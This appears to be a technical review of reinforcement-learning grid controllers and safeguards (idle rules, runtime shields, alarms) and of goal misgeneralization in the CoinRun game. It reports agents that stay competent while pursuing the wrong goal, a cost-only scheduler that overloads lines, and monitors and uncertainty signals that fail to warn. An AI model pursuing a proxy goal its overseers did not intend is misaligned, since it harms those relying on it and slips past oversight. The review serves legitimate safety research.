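A Grid2Op episode runs in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives the output of every generator, the demand of every load, the loading of every line, and how each substation connects its equipment. It can then disconnect or reconnect a line, or split a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that equipment attaches to, and moving some equipment to the second busbar turns one node of the network into two and reroutes power. The agent can also change the output of generators, which operators call redispatching, or charge and discharge any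 batteries on the grid. Switching costs almost nothing, but redispatching requires compensating power plant owners.

By default, the agent may switch one line and reconfigure one substation per step, and it must wait before changing the same equipment again. It still has many actions to choose from. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count 55 possible reconfigurations for a substation with four lines, two generators and a load. On larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000.

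A grid agent has limited time to relieve an overloaded line. Under the default settings given in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a line trips if its loading stays above 1 for more than two steps, or immediately if it reaches 2. It cannot be reconnected for the next ten steps. Its power moves to the remaining lines at once and may overload them too. In the earlier three-line example, the storm leaves two lines at a loading of 1.2. If the agent then sends no command, both lines trip after about a quarter of an hour and the load loses its supply.

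An episode ends early, called a "game over", when a load or generator loses its connection or the grid breaks into separate parts. Researchers usually report the survival rate, the share of planned steps that the grid completed. This number doesn't distinguish an agent that caused a collapse from one that failed to prevent it. Telling them apart requires running the same episodes with no commands. The competitions build this comparison into their score. Doing nothing scores 0, safely completing an episode scores 80 and an immediate blackout scores −100, so an agent with a negative score did worse than if it had sent no commands.

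### Compared with doing nothing

Van der Sar and colleagues compared PPO agents with a non-learning "greedy" controller on a grid with 14 substations, in episodes of about 8,000 steps, or four weeks. They consulted the trained PPO agents only when a line's loading exceeded 0.95. The greedy controller simulates every available action one step ahead and takes the one that gives the lowest peak loading. In half of the tests, an opponent program disconnected lines without warning.

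| Controller | Survival without line attacks | Survival with line attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% |

Both PPO agents kept the grid running longer than doing nothing did in both conditions. Under attack, though, the first agent averaged only about 31 hours, against 13 hours for doing nothing. Unfamiliarity with attacks explains only part of this drop, since the agent trained with attacks did little better and even the greedy search fell to 9%. Repeated outages make this grid very hard to run with switching alone.

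Much of the PPO agent's remaining advantage came from a hand-written rule. All the learned agents used this rule, which reconnected a line as soon as the simulator showed that this would help. When the researchers removed it from the agent trained without attacks, survival under attack fell from 4.7% to 2.4%, erasing about four-fifths of the agent's lead over doing nothing. The study did not test the rule without a neural network, so it is unclear whether the network added anything during the attacks.

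Under attack, replacing the list of 133 actions with nine chosen by experts also raised survival, from 4.7% to 5.4% for the first PPO agent and from 5.7% to 6.9% for the second. Without attacks, the shorter list cut the greedy search's survival from 100% to 52%, so it removed useful actions as well as risky ones.

### An agent that was unsafe from the start

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers to check whether a high rate of overloads after a change in conditions is due to the change. They tested agents in their own simulator, which uses a linear approximation of power flow, on a standard grid with 118 buses (the nodes where equipment connects), 186 lines and 54 generators. Every half hour, the agent decides which generators should run and sets a preferred output for each. An optimiser then sets the actual outputs, following the preferences where the limits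 allow. Overloads presumably remain when the generators the agent left running cannot serve the load within the line limits.

One PPO agent was rewarded only for low operating cost. Another used a Lagrangian penalty, which subtracts λ times each type of violation from the reward and raises λ while violations continue. Two fixed rules served as baselines. "Merit order" switches on the cheapest generators until their capacity covers demand plus a 5% reserve, and ignores line limits. "All-on" keeps every generator running. The table gives the share of half-hour steps with an overload under normal conditions, with line ratings cut to 85%, and with demand raised by 15%.

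| Controller | Cost per day, normal | Normal | Lower line ratings | Higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost only | £1.58 million | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Merit order | £2.89 million | 12% | 34% | 17% |
| PPO with penalties | £3.50 million | 6% | 16% | 9% |
| All-on | £4.34 million | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The cost-only agent overloaded lines in more than a third of steps before any stress. That baseline made up nearly three-quarters of its overload rate under the lower ratings, and the shift added the rest. Pan and colleagues also tracked the agent on the training period, where its overloads became more frequent as training went on and its costs fell. The overloads in the "normal" test therefore cannot be attributed solely to the mild shift between the training data, which ran from April to December 2025, and the test data, which used British demand from January to March 2026. The agent had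 learned to save money by running fewer generators, and its reward did not penalize the overloads that followed.

Most warning signals would miss this kind of failure. The inputs are familiar, so a detector for unusual inputs would not flag them. The agent's critic estimates only future cost, so a favourable estimate would be accurate even while a line is overloaded. Because the fault is in the reward, no measure of the neural network's uncertainty can reveal it.

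The shift itself did harm, though not only to learned controllers. Under the lower ratings, the overload rate rose by 21 percentage points for merit order and by 14 for the cost-only agent. Part of the rise would occur even if flows stayed the same, because a line's loading is its flow divided by its rating. A line at a loading of 0.9 moves to 1.06 when its rating falls to 85%. The agents' inputs included each line's loading, so they had the information needed to respond. Yet both agents probably kept much the same schedules, since the daily cost of the cost-only agent moved only from £1.58 million to £1.57 million and that of the agent with penalties stayed at £3.50 million.

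This task has no do-nothing baseline, but all-on comes close because it ignores the measurements. It overloaded lines less often than either agent in all three conditions, though it cost 24% more than the agent with penalties. It would therefore be a reasonable default action, at least for a few hours, if a grid's learned scheduler went silent.

In another of the suite's tasks, the researchers did test doing nothing, and it was the worst option. Twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads help keep the voltage on a local distribution network within a permitted band. When that band was narrower than in training, doing nothing led to violations in 8.7 half-hour steps a day. Learned controllers with a fixed penalty for violations reduced this to 4.9, but those with a Lagrangian penalty reduced it only to 7.9. With heavier load, the corresponding figures were 0.93, 0.23 and 0.83. Under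 both shifts, the Lagrangian penalty, though more elaborate, lost most of the benefit of acting.

Penalties also failed in Marchesini and colleagues' tests on the 14-substation grid, where a PPO agent with a Lagrangian penalty overloaded lines even more severely than agents without one. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. So although penalties produced the improvement from 36% to 6% on the 118-bus grid, an engineer can't count on them to do the same on other grids.

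### Leaving a healthy grid alone

A simpler safeguard is to keep the agent from acting when the grid has no problem. Marchesini and colleagues tested this with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC, in episodes that simulate a month of operation. DQN estimates the value Q of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy directly. SAC trains a policy alongside critics and adds a bonus for randomness. On each grid in the table, the agent chose from 50 switching actions.

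The study labels its three versions V, I and R. V ("vanilla") is the plain algorithm, which chooses an action at every step. I ("idle") consults the agent only when a line reaches 95% of its limit, and otherwise sends no command. R ("recovery") uses the same threshold, but otherwise returns the substations to their original configuration, one per step. The figures are average survival rates.

| Algorithm and grid | Plain (V) | Idle (I) | Recovery (R) |
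|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 14 substations | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| PPO, 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SAC, 14 substations | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| DQN, 118 substations with line attacks | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| PPO, 118 substations with line attacks | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The plain DQN kept the small grid running for about two days of the month. With the idle rule, it lasted more than three weeks. It did this with less practice, because each training run had a 48-hour limit and the versions with rules ran more slowly.

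One reason is that the rule removes most of the opportunities for error. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes a ruinous choice in one decision out of a thousand. Over 8,000 decisions, its chance of avoiding every such choice is 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. If it decides only when the grid needs attention, and that is 2% of steps, it makes 160 decisions and the chance rises to 85%. An agent that is nearly always right can therefore still fail within days if it decides at every step.

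The DQN is especially vulnerable because overestimating just one of the 50 actions is enough to make it choose that action over doing nothing, as in the earlier example of switch B. The idle rule also focuses training on the states where a decision matters. Random exploration may account for some of the gap too. The survival figures appear to come from training episodes, in which a DQN sometimes acts at random to explore, and the idle rule would block most of those random actions as well.

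In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues report no result for an agent that does nothing throughout. On a closely related grid in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, an agent that did nothing survived 20.9% of the time, three times as long as the plain DQN. Only the *RL2Grid* grid includes maintenance outages, but this *RL2Grid* agent probably still did worse than doing nothing would have.

The survey has more direct evidence, from an experiment that changed only the threshold for consulting the agent. PPO agents that trained and ran with a threshold of 0.99 survived 97.1% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 for the same networks on the same grid, without adding a storm or attack, cut survival to 17.8%, below the 20.9% for doing nothing. The agents now had to act on moderately loaded grids, which they had not done in training, and they kept issuing switching commands. Agents that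 both trained and ran with a threshold of 0.8 survived 45.0% of the time. Acting more often therefore reduced survival even with suitable training, and acting in unfamiliar states reduced it much further.

The idle rule is a form of abstention, but it depends on the highest measured line loading, not on the network's confidence. This makes it easy to check, but it also means the rule reacts only once a line is already heavily loaded. The three parallel lines in the earlier example pass the test before the storm, although they are one outage away from an overload. Under line attacks on the 118-substation grid, the idle versions survived less than a fifth of the month. The recovery rule did better there, perhaps because the original configuration leaves more routes for the power when a line fails.

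### Testing each command before it takes effect

Unlike an idle rule, which decides when to consult the agent, a runtime shield checks the action the agent proposes. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) adds such a shield to agents in Grid2Op. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with the proposed action. If the highest predicted loading is within the limit, the shield lets the action through; otherwise, it vetoes the action and sends a replacement.

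The paper describes the shield's replacement action in two ways. In the main text, the shield searches a short prepared list and picks the safe action that differs from the proposed one in the fewest controls. In the appendix, it does nothing. The limit also differs, at 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in the other.

On the three-line grid, the shield would veto a proposal to open a line both before and after the storm. Before the storm, it can safely replace the proposal with doing nothing. After the storm, doing nothing also fails the shield's test because it leaves the lines overloaded. The shield can still prevent the worse outcome, but it has no safe action to substitute unless its list of replacements includes shedding enough load.

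Malik trained PPO agents on the 14-substation grid and tested them in episodes of up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. Under normal conditions, the unshielded agent survived 164 steps on average over 30 episodes, and the shielded one 188. Random actions behind the same shield survived 102, so the shield could not make up for a poor policy. Malik then forced a line out of service and averaged the results over 20 episodes:

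| Controller after a forced outage | Steps survived, of 200 | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded PPO | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Shielded PPO | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the PPO agent's survival and vetoed about one in seven of its proposed actions. The vetoes are some of the best evidence in these studies that an agent keeps proposing harmful actions after an outage, but they aren't conclusive. Once the grid is overloaded, the shield's test also rejects actions that would help, such as one that would lower the loading from 1.3 to 1.1. Lines still exceeded their limits despite the shield, with an average peak loading of 1.14, so safety did not always hold in this experiment, although Malik describes it as "a runtime invariant".

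The hierarchical policy chooses among prepared switching goals, and a lower layer carries them out. It survived every episode, with the shield vetoing about one action every four episodes. At that rate, the shield can have contributed little, so the policy and its restricted choices probably explain the survival. A stress test of the same policy without the shield would settle this, but the paper does not include one.

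Malik's study also has no do-nothing baseline. Van der Sar and colleagues used the same 14-substation environment, and their 20.9% for doing nothing amounts to about 1,700 steps, more than eight times the length of Malik's episodes. An average can hide early failures, but doing nothing would probably have outlasted Malik's unshielded agent, which survived 164 steps even without an outage. Under repeated line attacks in van der Sar's study, doing nothing lasted about 155 steps. Under outages in Malik's study, the shielded agent lasted 158 steps and the unshielded one 50. The outages in the two studies differ, so this is only a rough comparison. If it holds, the shield mainly made a harmful agent about as good as doing nothing.

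Malik also tested the agents on a larger grid without retraining them. The unshielded agent survived all 200 steps on this grid, and its average peak loading was 0.88, almost the same as the complete system's 0.87. This test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that an ordinary agent is inadequate without the added structure.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper has a single author, and its main tables rest on 20 to 30 episodes with no measure of spread. It gives the larger grid 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another, although the 59-line grid in *RL2Grid* has 36 substations. The main text lists redispatching and reconnection among the actions, but the appendix allows only doing nothing or disconnecting a single line, which would leave the agent few ways to relieve an overload. The text also still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures. A shield plausibly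 helps a poor agent after an outage, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Even a well-tested shield depends on the accuracy of its simulator. In these experiments the grid was itself simulated, so the shield's model was about as accurate as a model can be. On a real grid, a line rated at 100 MW might safely carry only 85 MW in hot, still air. A shield that uses the nominal rating would approve an action that puts 95 MW on the line, because it predicts a loading of 0.95 when the true loading is 1.12. Looking only one step ahead also misses overloads that develop more slowly. The shield approves an action that leaves a line at a loading of 0.97, even if demand will rise by 5% over the next hour and no later action can relieve the line. Malik acknowledges both problems and proposes longer simulations as future work.

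When a good simulator is available, the main reason to use a learned agent is speed. The greedy search in the survey used only simulation and survived every attack-free episode, compared with 87% for PPO. But the search took about 370 milliseconds to test 133 actions, while the PPO agent took 2 milliseconds to choose one. At the same rate, searching 65,000 actions would take three minutes, and each simulation takes longer on a larger grid. A shield needs only one simulation for each action the agent proposes, plus a few more after a veto. It also works when the agent is confidently wrong, unlike a handover triggered by the agent's own uncertainty.

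### False measurements

A line outage changes the grid itself, but an agent can also fail because its measurements are wrong. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) altered the inputs of a Grid2Op agent but not the true state of the grid. The agent ran the 14-substation grid in 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps. Wibowo and colleagues found no sensor changes of this kind in the studies they mapped.

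The mildest disturbance imitated ordinary faults. At each step, with a set probability, the program picked one measurement and either set it to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. When the probability was 20%, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with clean data, and survival stayed above 90% at most higher probabilities. But the reward per action fell sharply because the agent took many more actions to achieve a similar result. Those actions were also almost completely different from the ones it chose on clean data, with a similarity score of about 0.005, where 1 means identical.

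The researchers then trained a second agent to choose when and how to corrupt the data. It could replace measurements with zero or a very large number, or shift them by up to 10%, a margin chosen because the usual consistency checks on grid data don't detect it. Survival fell below 30% of the normal level. This attacker changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps, while constant random faults changed 34 and did far less damage. The timing of wrong commands evidently matters more than their number. But a grid operator's software should easily catch zeros and huge values, so the result may overstate the danger from an attacker who has to stay hidden.

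Tjhay and colleagues don't compare the agent with doing nothing, a policy that false measurements can't affect because it doesn't use them. The idle rule and the runtime shield do use measurements, so false ones can affect both. If a false reading shows an overloaded line at 0.8, the idle rule doesn't call the agent, and a shield that starts from the same reading tests each command on an incorrect grid state.

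## A game agent that kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal

The cost-only scheduler on the 118-bus grid overloaded lines because its reward left overloads out. A controller can fail in a similar way even when its reward is correct. If two goals require the same actions throughout training, an agent earns the same reward for pursuing either, and it may learn the one its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The best-known example comes from a video game, where failures do no harm and researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

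### A coin that always lay on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and earns a reward only by collecting a single coin at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

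Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021, revised in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They then moved the coin to a random place that the character could still reach. The agent crossed the levels as skilfully as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end, collecting the coin only when it lay in the way. Randomly selected recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show another agent trained this way doing the same. It dodges the monsters and reaches the end, but has earned no reward when time runs out.

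Counting collected coins can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similarly trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only cycled through moves to the right collected it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent avoided monsters and lava and got stuck less, and so just ran into more coins by accident. This explanation is supported by the agent's behaviour in one level, where it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

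The remaining 41% includes levels in which the character died or got stuck on the way, so it is not a rate of goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues count dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as a failure of the objective.

### Separating the coin from the wall

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often they moved it, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, estimated that moving the coin just 2% of the time cut this failure to about a third. The commenter also noticed that failures of capability became more common. This may be because an agent learns from a few randomly placed coins that running right is not enough, but doesn't get the practice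 it needs to do anything harder.

An agent can learn to pursue the coin even if the coin doesn't appear all over the level in training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent collected it wherever it lay in the test. Placing it there in training put it far enough from the wall that the two were no longer interchangeable as goals.

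An engineer can apply this remedy only after noticing which two things always occur together in training. Suppose every overload in a grid simulator starts on the same northern line. An agent could learn to unload that line rather than whichever line is overloaded. Varying the demand or the weather would not correct this unless it also made other lines overload.

Besides a position, an agent can learn to pursue a colour or an object it needs for the reward in place of the intended goal. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, because nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent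 went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but outside training the best policies for the second score very badly on the first. If a training method guarantees only a capable agent that is optimal in training, it can produce an agent that pursues the second objective. The lemma does not show how often this happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict, from an agent's training history, which goal it will pursue in an unfamiliar environment. It uses a toy setting where agents learn to pursue one object or two in succession.

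### Why it does not look like a malfunction

Armstrong and colleagues define the failure using two rewards. Let R be the intended reward, here for getting the coin, and R′ another reward, here for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the agent's policy is close to the best policy for each reward. After the shift, it is still close to the best policy for R′ but no longer close to the best policy for R.

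Koch and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour. They attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps predict what it will do, without assuming that the network stores the goal anywhere.

The researchers also tested whether a formal measure could distinguish skilled pursuit of the wrong goal from clumsiness. The measure estimates the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some destination rather than a simple device reacting to whatever is in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, a path to the goal's old location scored 0.9999. A random path, imitating a policy that had memorised one route and then started elsewhere, scored 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths, so the test provides little evidence about real networks. Paths to the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so the measure can't distinguish competent pursuit of the right goal from competent pursuit of the wrong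 one.

An operator watching for jerky movements or random commands would therefore have seen nothing wrong in CoinRun until the character reached the wall. Koch and colleagues argue that the agent's competence makes such failures more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can steer towards arbitrarily bad states. CoinRun shows how this kind of failure happens, but it does not demonstrate the danger, since the worst result in the game is a score of zero.

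The critic's value estimates gave no useful warning either. Across 950 images, they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So in the test levels, the critic predicted the highest return at a wall where there was usually nothing to collect. This is the second sense of confidence given earlier, a high value estimate just before a failure.

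The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the goal of getting the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the character ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy's goal is best described as "move right" and the critic's as "be at the wall". A monitor could have detected the estimate falling as the character ran on past the wall, but by then the character would have left the coin far behind.

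### Does harmful skill have to come from training?

In *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) warned that training data may leave an important ambiguity unresolved. A system frozen after training could then "just keep messing things up, over and over again". Limiting these errors requires feedback during use, and sparse feedback corrects them slowly. If a random 1% of decisions receive feedback, a misconception causes, on average, about 99 uncorrected bad decisions for each one corrected. The CoinRun agent received no feedback after training, so it had no way to learn that the coin mattered.

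Christiano later distinguished benign failures, in which a system doesn't know how to handle a new situation and performs badly, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. He argued that malign failures should be easier to find because they require intelligence. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, improves only the parts of the network that affect its results in training, so a part that does nothing in training cannot become intelligent. A malign failure therefore has to use machinery that already runs in training, and researchers can look for that machinery without imagining every possible new situation.

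Someone in a forum discussion turned this into a stronger conjecture: an agent trained on the right objective that moves too far from its training conditions to stay aligned will also stop acting intelligently. They also doubted it, since a network might contain skilled parts that still receive familiar inputs when the situation as a whole is new. For example, an agent fighting for one army might defect to another in unfamiliar conditions and still fight well. One respondent rejected the conjecture outright, arguing that machinery can keep working as it did in training without serving the same goal. Another pointed out that the concepts an agent's good conduct depends on may break down before those its skills depend on.

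CoinRun fits Christiano's premise, because the agent practised all its running and jumping in training, but it is a counterexample to the conjecture. The reward was correct, yet moving the coin was enough to make the agent's behaviour diverge from the reward while leaving its skill intact. The defecting soldier is a different case because that agent would change sides, whereas "move right" describes the CoinRun agent equally well before and after the coin was moved. The CoinRun agent never dropped the goal of getting the coin, because its training never required that goal in particular.

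The experiment also shows that the problem can be hard to detect in training. An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun and found that its critic seemed to assign positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved, that value had generally disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, commented that the two had used a slightly different version of the game from the one the network was trained on, which may account for part of the change. Even so, a researcher who inspected only the training levels could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin.

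Another participant in the forum discussion suggested shutting a system down whenever its inputs do not fit the patterns in its training data. The objection was that a dangerous new situation may still fit those patterns well enough. For example, a factory robot might encounter a new machine that resembles the old ones but has AI features of its own. A coin in the wrong place is a similar case, because it covers only a few pixels of an otherwise ordinary scene.

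### Asking for help at the wrong moment

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask for help from a mentor, a second PPO agent trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked, the mentor chose the action for that step. Each method ran on 1,000 levels.

The first five methods used the policy's own output. The agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action was low, when the probability of the action it had sampled was low, when the raw score of either action was low, or when the probabilities were spread widely over the actions. Raw scores keep information that the softmax removes, but here they worked no better than probabilities. The experiments did not test disagreement between several networks, another common signal.

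They set each threshold from the agent's behaviour in training, so 20% of training steps fell below a threshold at the 20th percentile. In the test levels, the agent asked for help on very close to 20% of steps at that threshold. Other percentiles matched in the same way. This is direct evidence about confidence, which most of the grid studies lack. If the moved coin had made the policy less certain overall, a larger share of steps would have fallen below the threshold than in training.

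All five methods still collected more coins than the agent did alone, even when it asked rarely. The gain depended on how often it asked, so Trinh and colleagues report it as a curve. But the agent seldom asked when it met the coin and most often asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past. The researchers suggest it asked there because the level had not ended with a reward as expected. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended at the coin, so the policy had little practice at standing against the wall.

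They then trained a separate network, Deep-SVDD, to recognise unusual observations. It learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new one by its distance from the centre. It barely improved on the first five methods when given raw screen images, but did clearly better when given the output of the agent's last internal layer.

Neither version beat asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at each step clearly outperformed the five methods based on the policy's output and about matched Deep-SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake. If the character is near the coin for ten steps and the agent asks with probability 0.1 at each, the chance of at least one action from the mentor in that time is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, compared with zero for a signal that triggers only at the wall.

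### The coin that the network may not have represented

To see how much better a request rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two of them directly on the shifted levels, an advantage that a deployed system would rarely have. Both did much better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. They differed in what they received as input:

| Input to the request rule | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
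|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's last internal layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Under the first rule, the agent asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. Under the second, it asked near ledges, regardless of the coin. The second rule worked well without any information about the coin because many coins lay on ledges, where the agent might otherwise jump over them. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not capture the coin's existence. If that is right, no threshold on that state could have triggered a request at the right moment.

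The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The second rule may have come to depend on ledges because they were a good enough cue, even if the layer contained a faint trace of the coin. jbkjr and Langosco found that some of their network's features responded to coins, though inconsistently, which suggests such a trace. Training a small model to predict the coin's position from the layer would test more directly whether the layer represents the coin. Either way, the agent did not need a detailed representation of the coin, because the wall predicted the reward just as well.

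A readable policy avoids the need for a warning signal during use. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree instead of a neural network. One test used a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The finished tree showed that the agent had solved that one layout without learning to reach a goal in general. This flaw would be much harder to see in a policy that works from camera images.

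Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. At each step, a rule decides whether the agent or an expert is in control, and the score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes. At the highest penalty, always using the expert scores about zero. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell substantially short of the best possible rule.

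The agent in this benchmark never meets the expert in training, so the researchers had to choose between rules by simulating the pairing on the training tasks, with the original agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the novice. The simulation predicted performance well enough to be useful, and Danesh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the rules they tried. However, this method probably misses goal misgeneralization. The undertrained copy lacks skill, which was not the CoinRun agent's problem. And because the coin is always on the right in the training tasks, the simulation can't include an agent running past it.

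### Asking before an irreversible error

A late request does little harm in a game that restarts. Most learning theory also accepts errors as long as their average rate falls towards zero. An algorithm whose total errors grow as the square root of the number of steps meets that standard. But over a year of five-minute steps on a power grid, about 105,000 steps, it could still make about 324 errors, and one of them might cause a blackout.

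*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a stricter standard. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. Its chance of getting through all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, and the aim is to bring this close to the mentor's own chance. The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only by asking the mentor, who supplies the action each time.

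Their first result is negative. In general, any algorithm that asks on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The second result is positive but needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. The other, called local generalization, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, and m the mentor's policy, then

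|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.5, reusing the earlier advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.05. Under these assumptions, both the total shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps with a request go to zero as T grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same principle to environments in which actions have lasting effects. The agent follows its ordinary algorithm when the current state is close to relevant ones it has asked about, and otherwise asks.

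Both guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor, whose attention is limited if the mentor is human, and on how similarity is measured. If the measure leaves out the coin, a level with the coin underfoot and one with the coin at the end look the same, although they require different actions. The agent would then reuse the wrong advice instead of asking. So the theory identifies what an agent's representation has to contain, but it does not remove the problem that Trinh and colleagues found.

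Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, take the opposite approach to a state the agent has never met. Their agent keeps acting and chooses the action with the highest average value over the states it already knows. They prove that its losses grow more slowly than the number of episodes, but the agent restarts from the same state each episode, so no error is permanent. They also assume that unknown states are, with high probability, no more valuable than the average known one. On the overloaded grid after the storm, this rule could favour doing nothing over shedding load, just as a value network that falls back on averages would.

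## Grid agents asked to warn an operator before they fail

The CoinRun agent could ask for help at any step, but it mostly asked after it had run past the coin. If a grid agent asks too late, the operator has no time to prevent a blackout. RTE held a competition on this problem in 2021. Agents had improved at running grids over RTE's earlier contests, but Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, judged that they were still far from ready to work alone or to be trusted by operators. The new contest therefore asked agents to run a grid and send an alarm when they were likely to fail.

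### A budget for the operator's attention

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and results of a competition that drew 100 participants. The agents ran a 36-substation grid in Grid2Op through 24 one-week scenarios. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, choosing heavily loaded lines more often.

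The agent had to specify in each alarm which of three areas of the grid was in danger. No human received the alarm, and the agent stayed in control after sending it. The competition therefore tested whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether an operator could have prevented them.

A number called the attention budget stands in for the operator. Each alarm uses 1, and an agent with less than 1 left cannot send any. The budget recovers by 1.5 a day while the agent sends no alarms, up to a cap of 3. An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in a row, but must then wait 16 hours before sending another.

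An alarm was useful only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the collapse, and ideally 35 minutes before. Marot and colleagues considered anything later too late for an operator to study the problem, and anything earlier too unspecific. An agent that completed the week received an alarm score of 100, however many alarms it had sent. A collapse without a useful alarm scored −200. For a useful alarm, the paper prints a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes. The published scores fit a squared version instead, which appears in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*:

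alarm score = 100 × (1 − (d/25)²) × A

Here d is the distance from 35 minutes, and A is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 2/3 if it did not. The formula gives zero for an alarm exactly 10 minutes before the collapse, and the code then counts that alarm as missed.

Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%. A perfect alarm before a collapse scored 300 points more than no alarm, which added 90 points to that week's total. An agent that completed 16 of the 24 weeks and failed in the other 8 without a useful alarm would have had an average alarm score of 0.

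### Sixteen collapses

The two best agents, from the teams Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 weeks and failed in 8. Seven of the failed weeks were the same for both. Xd_silly's agent sent a useful alarm before five of its eight collapses, and SupremaciaChina's before four. The table shows how long before each collapse each agent sent its best alarm, and what that alarm scored.

| Scenario | Xd_silly | Score | SupremaciaChina | Score |
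|---|---|---|---|---|
| dec12_1 | 10 min | −200 | 10 min | −200 |
| dec12_2 | 45 min | 56 | 40 min | 64 |
| feb40_1 | 10 min | −200 | 15 min | 24 |
| jan28_1 | 20 min | 42.7 | 75 min | −200 |
| jan28_2 | 35 min | 66.7 | 45 min | 56 |
| jun01_1 | 35 min | 100 | completed | – |
| mar07_1 | completed | – | 10 min | −200 |
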